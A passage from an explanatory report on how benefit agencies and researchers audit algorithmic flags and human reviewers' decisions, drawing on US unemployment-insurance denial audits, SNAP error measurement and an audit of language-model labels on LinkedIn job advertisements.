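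Laboratories refused or failed to supply many of these slides, and after further exclusions the analysis covered 374 of the 613 (61%). The researchers treated the findings as representative because the included and missing slides were similar on nearly every recorded characteristic. That comparison can't rule out that laboratories were more reluctant to supply the slides showing their most embarrassing mistakes.

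### Denied unemployment claims

The existing audit that comes closest to checking upheld flags is in US unemployment insurance. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, state agencies draw random samples of denied claims every week. They sample separately from claims denied for monetary reasons (usually because the claimant hadn't earned enough), because of how the job ended, and for other reasons, so that the most common type doesn't crowd out the others.

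*Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the workers' rights organisation NELP, explains that states must take part in the audits, and that the audits cover at least 150 cases of each type a year. The audits' stated aim is to find system-wide problems so that agencies can prevent future errors.

A sample of 150 is enough to detect a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If 15 of 150 denials were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 6% to 16%. In a state with 20,000 such denials, that would mean between about 1,100 and 3,200 people wrongly denied.

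States draw the samples and enter the findings themselves, so the U.S. Department of Labor limits late changes. *UIPL 01-26*, a guidance letter to the states, barred each state from closing or reopening a 2025 audit case after 21 November 2025 until the state had confirmed that its data were accurate. The letter set a 1 December deadline for the Department to send each state its error rates for denied claims.

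These rates measure the share of denials that were wrong. To calculate a capture rate, a state would also need to know which denied claims an algorithm had flagged and how many wrong flags officials had overturned. The claims with overturned flags are among those the state paid.

The programme also samples paid claims, but an ordinary random sample would contain very few overturned flags. In the invented benefits example, 100 of the 9,100 paid claims had overturned flags, so a random sample of 500 paid claims would include only about five of them. States already sample different types of denial separately, so a state that uses an algorithm could add a separate sample of overturned flags.

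### Food assistance and the households left out of the sample

The US food-assistance programme SNAP also conducts thorough random audits, but its main error rate covers only people who received benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that states draw a random sample of recipient households each month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information about their circumstances. They then compare the correct benefit with the amount paid. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted differences above $56 as errors.

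The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits issued. A household that an official wrongly refused received no payment and isn't in the sample, so it can't affect the rate. Measuring wrongful refusals requires a sample of refused households.

The difference matters more now because, under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits starting in October 2027. Some could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A state could lower its rate by refusing doubtful applicants, including some who qualify.

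Chohlas-Wood simulates another way to lower it, in which an AI system flags possible errors for a person to check before the state pays. In the main simulation, using a risk model alone costs about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags. This result assumes, among other things, that the AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. The simulation varies these figures, but nobody has measured them.

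If a state recorded every AI flag and every reviewer's decision, some of those cases would later appear in its existing monthly audit of randomly sampled paid households. The state could then use the auditors' findings to estimate how often reviewers dismissed correct flags and how many errors the AI system overlooked. The monthly sample avoids partial verification among paid cases because selection doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision. The state would still need a separate audit of the applicants it refused.

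### An audit of AI-labelled job advertisements

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) checks both the records that an AI system flagged and those it did not. Researchers who use AI to label data often check only the flagged records. A language model had labelled each of 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as fully remote or not, and Farahat wanted to use these labels to estimate how pay differs between remote and other jobs.

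He first divided the advertisements into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag them, given the industry, experience level and type of work. He then sampled 650 advertisements, taking both flagged and unflagged ones from every group. A person and a second AI system read them without seeing the salary or the model's label.

The audit found 73 misses and 14 false positives, or about 5 misses for each false positive. But an unflagged advertisement in the sample usually represented many more advertisements than a flagged one did. After weighting to account for this, there were about 21 misses for each false positive.

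The model failed to flag 55% of the 4,787 jobs that employers had marked as remote in a separate field. Checking only the flagged records would have made the model look accurate, because about 95% of them were remote according to their own text.

That field was an imperfect reference standard. The model flagged some jobs that the employer hadn't marked as remote, and the text showed that 86% of these apparent false positives were remote. About half of the remote jobs that the model apparently missed had text that didn't mention the working arrangement. Farahat calculated the results twice, once relying on the employer's field for such advertisements and once counting them as not remote, and the estimated pay gap hardly changed.

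Most of the advertisements, about 28,500, were unflagged and contained no keyword for remote work. Readers examined 336 of these and found no remote jobs, which puts the share of remote jobs below about 0.9%, or roughly 250 advertisements. Before the second round of sampling, this limit was 3.3%, or about 940 advertisements. All 73 misses came from the other 4,700 or so unflagged advertisements. A simple keyword search had narrowed down where to look, but Farahat still had to sample the large group to show that it contained few misses.

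Which jobs the model missed mattered as well as how many. Among similar jobs, the missed remote ones paid about 8% more than those it caught, because better-paid jobs tended to have longer advertisements with the word "remote" further down. Using the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others, compared with about 15% after correction. By Farahat's calculation, about two thirds of the error would disappear if the model missed the same number of jobs at random. (He measured this against the employer's field.)

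An agency that treats its reviewers' decisions as data could run into the same problem. If reviewers mostly miss wrong flags on large claims, for example, the agency would underestimate how much money it wrongly withholds, even if it allowed for the correct number of misses. The audit should therefore record each claim's value as well as the verdict.

### What blinding changed in that audit

Farahat originally let the person reading the first 200 advertisements see the salaries. The advertisements were then reread with the salaries hidden. The share of jobs called remote rose with pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see salaries as when they were hidden. The AI reader showed no such pattern. Two hundred advertisements are too few to be sure of the difference, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

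He first tried to hide the salary by removing every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of advertisements this also removed the words that showed the job was remote. An agency that hides an algorithm's score from its panel could make the same mistake, for instance by deleting a whole note that contains both the score and the claimant's explanation, so it is safer to remove only the score.

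The two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of advertisements before reconciling their verdicts. Many disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote, and Farahat settled those with one written rule.

He also checked 38 randomly chosen advertisements that the AI reader had classed as on-site or unclear, and overturned none of the decisions that affected whether a job counted as remote. But this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, and even a 1% error rate would matter in a group of 28,500, so the check is only weak evidence that the classifications are accurate enough.

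### Whether anyone uses the medical corrections

None of these programmes applies the Begg–Greenes correction or multiple imputation to people's decisions about AI output. The recall formula in the Broiler Chicken order scales up each group the same way Begg–Greenes does, but the order doesn't cite medical research. Farahat credits his method to survey sampling and prediction-powered inference, and his reference list doesn't include Begg and Greenes. The Duke study of health-record algorithms aims to correct partial verification bias, but it measures an algorithm's accuracy, not a reviewer's.

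The court, the state unemployment agencies and Farahat all draw cases at random, so ordinary sampling weights are enough as long as somebody reaches a verdict on every sampled case. This suggests why an organisation might not look for corrections such as Begg–Greenes and imputation, though a handful of programmes can't show that nobody has tried them on human review. The corrections are more useful to an agency that can't choose whom it checks, or whose sample has gaps, as the Polish sample did.
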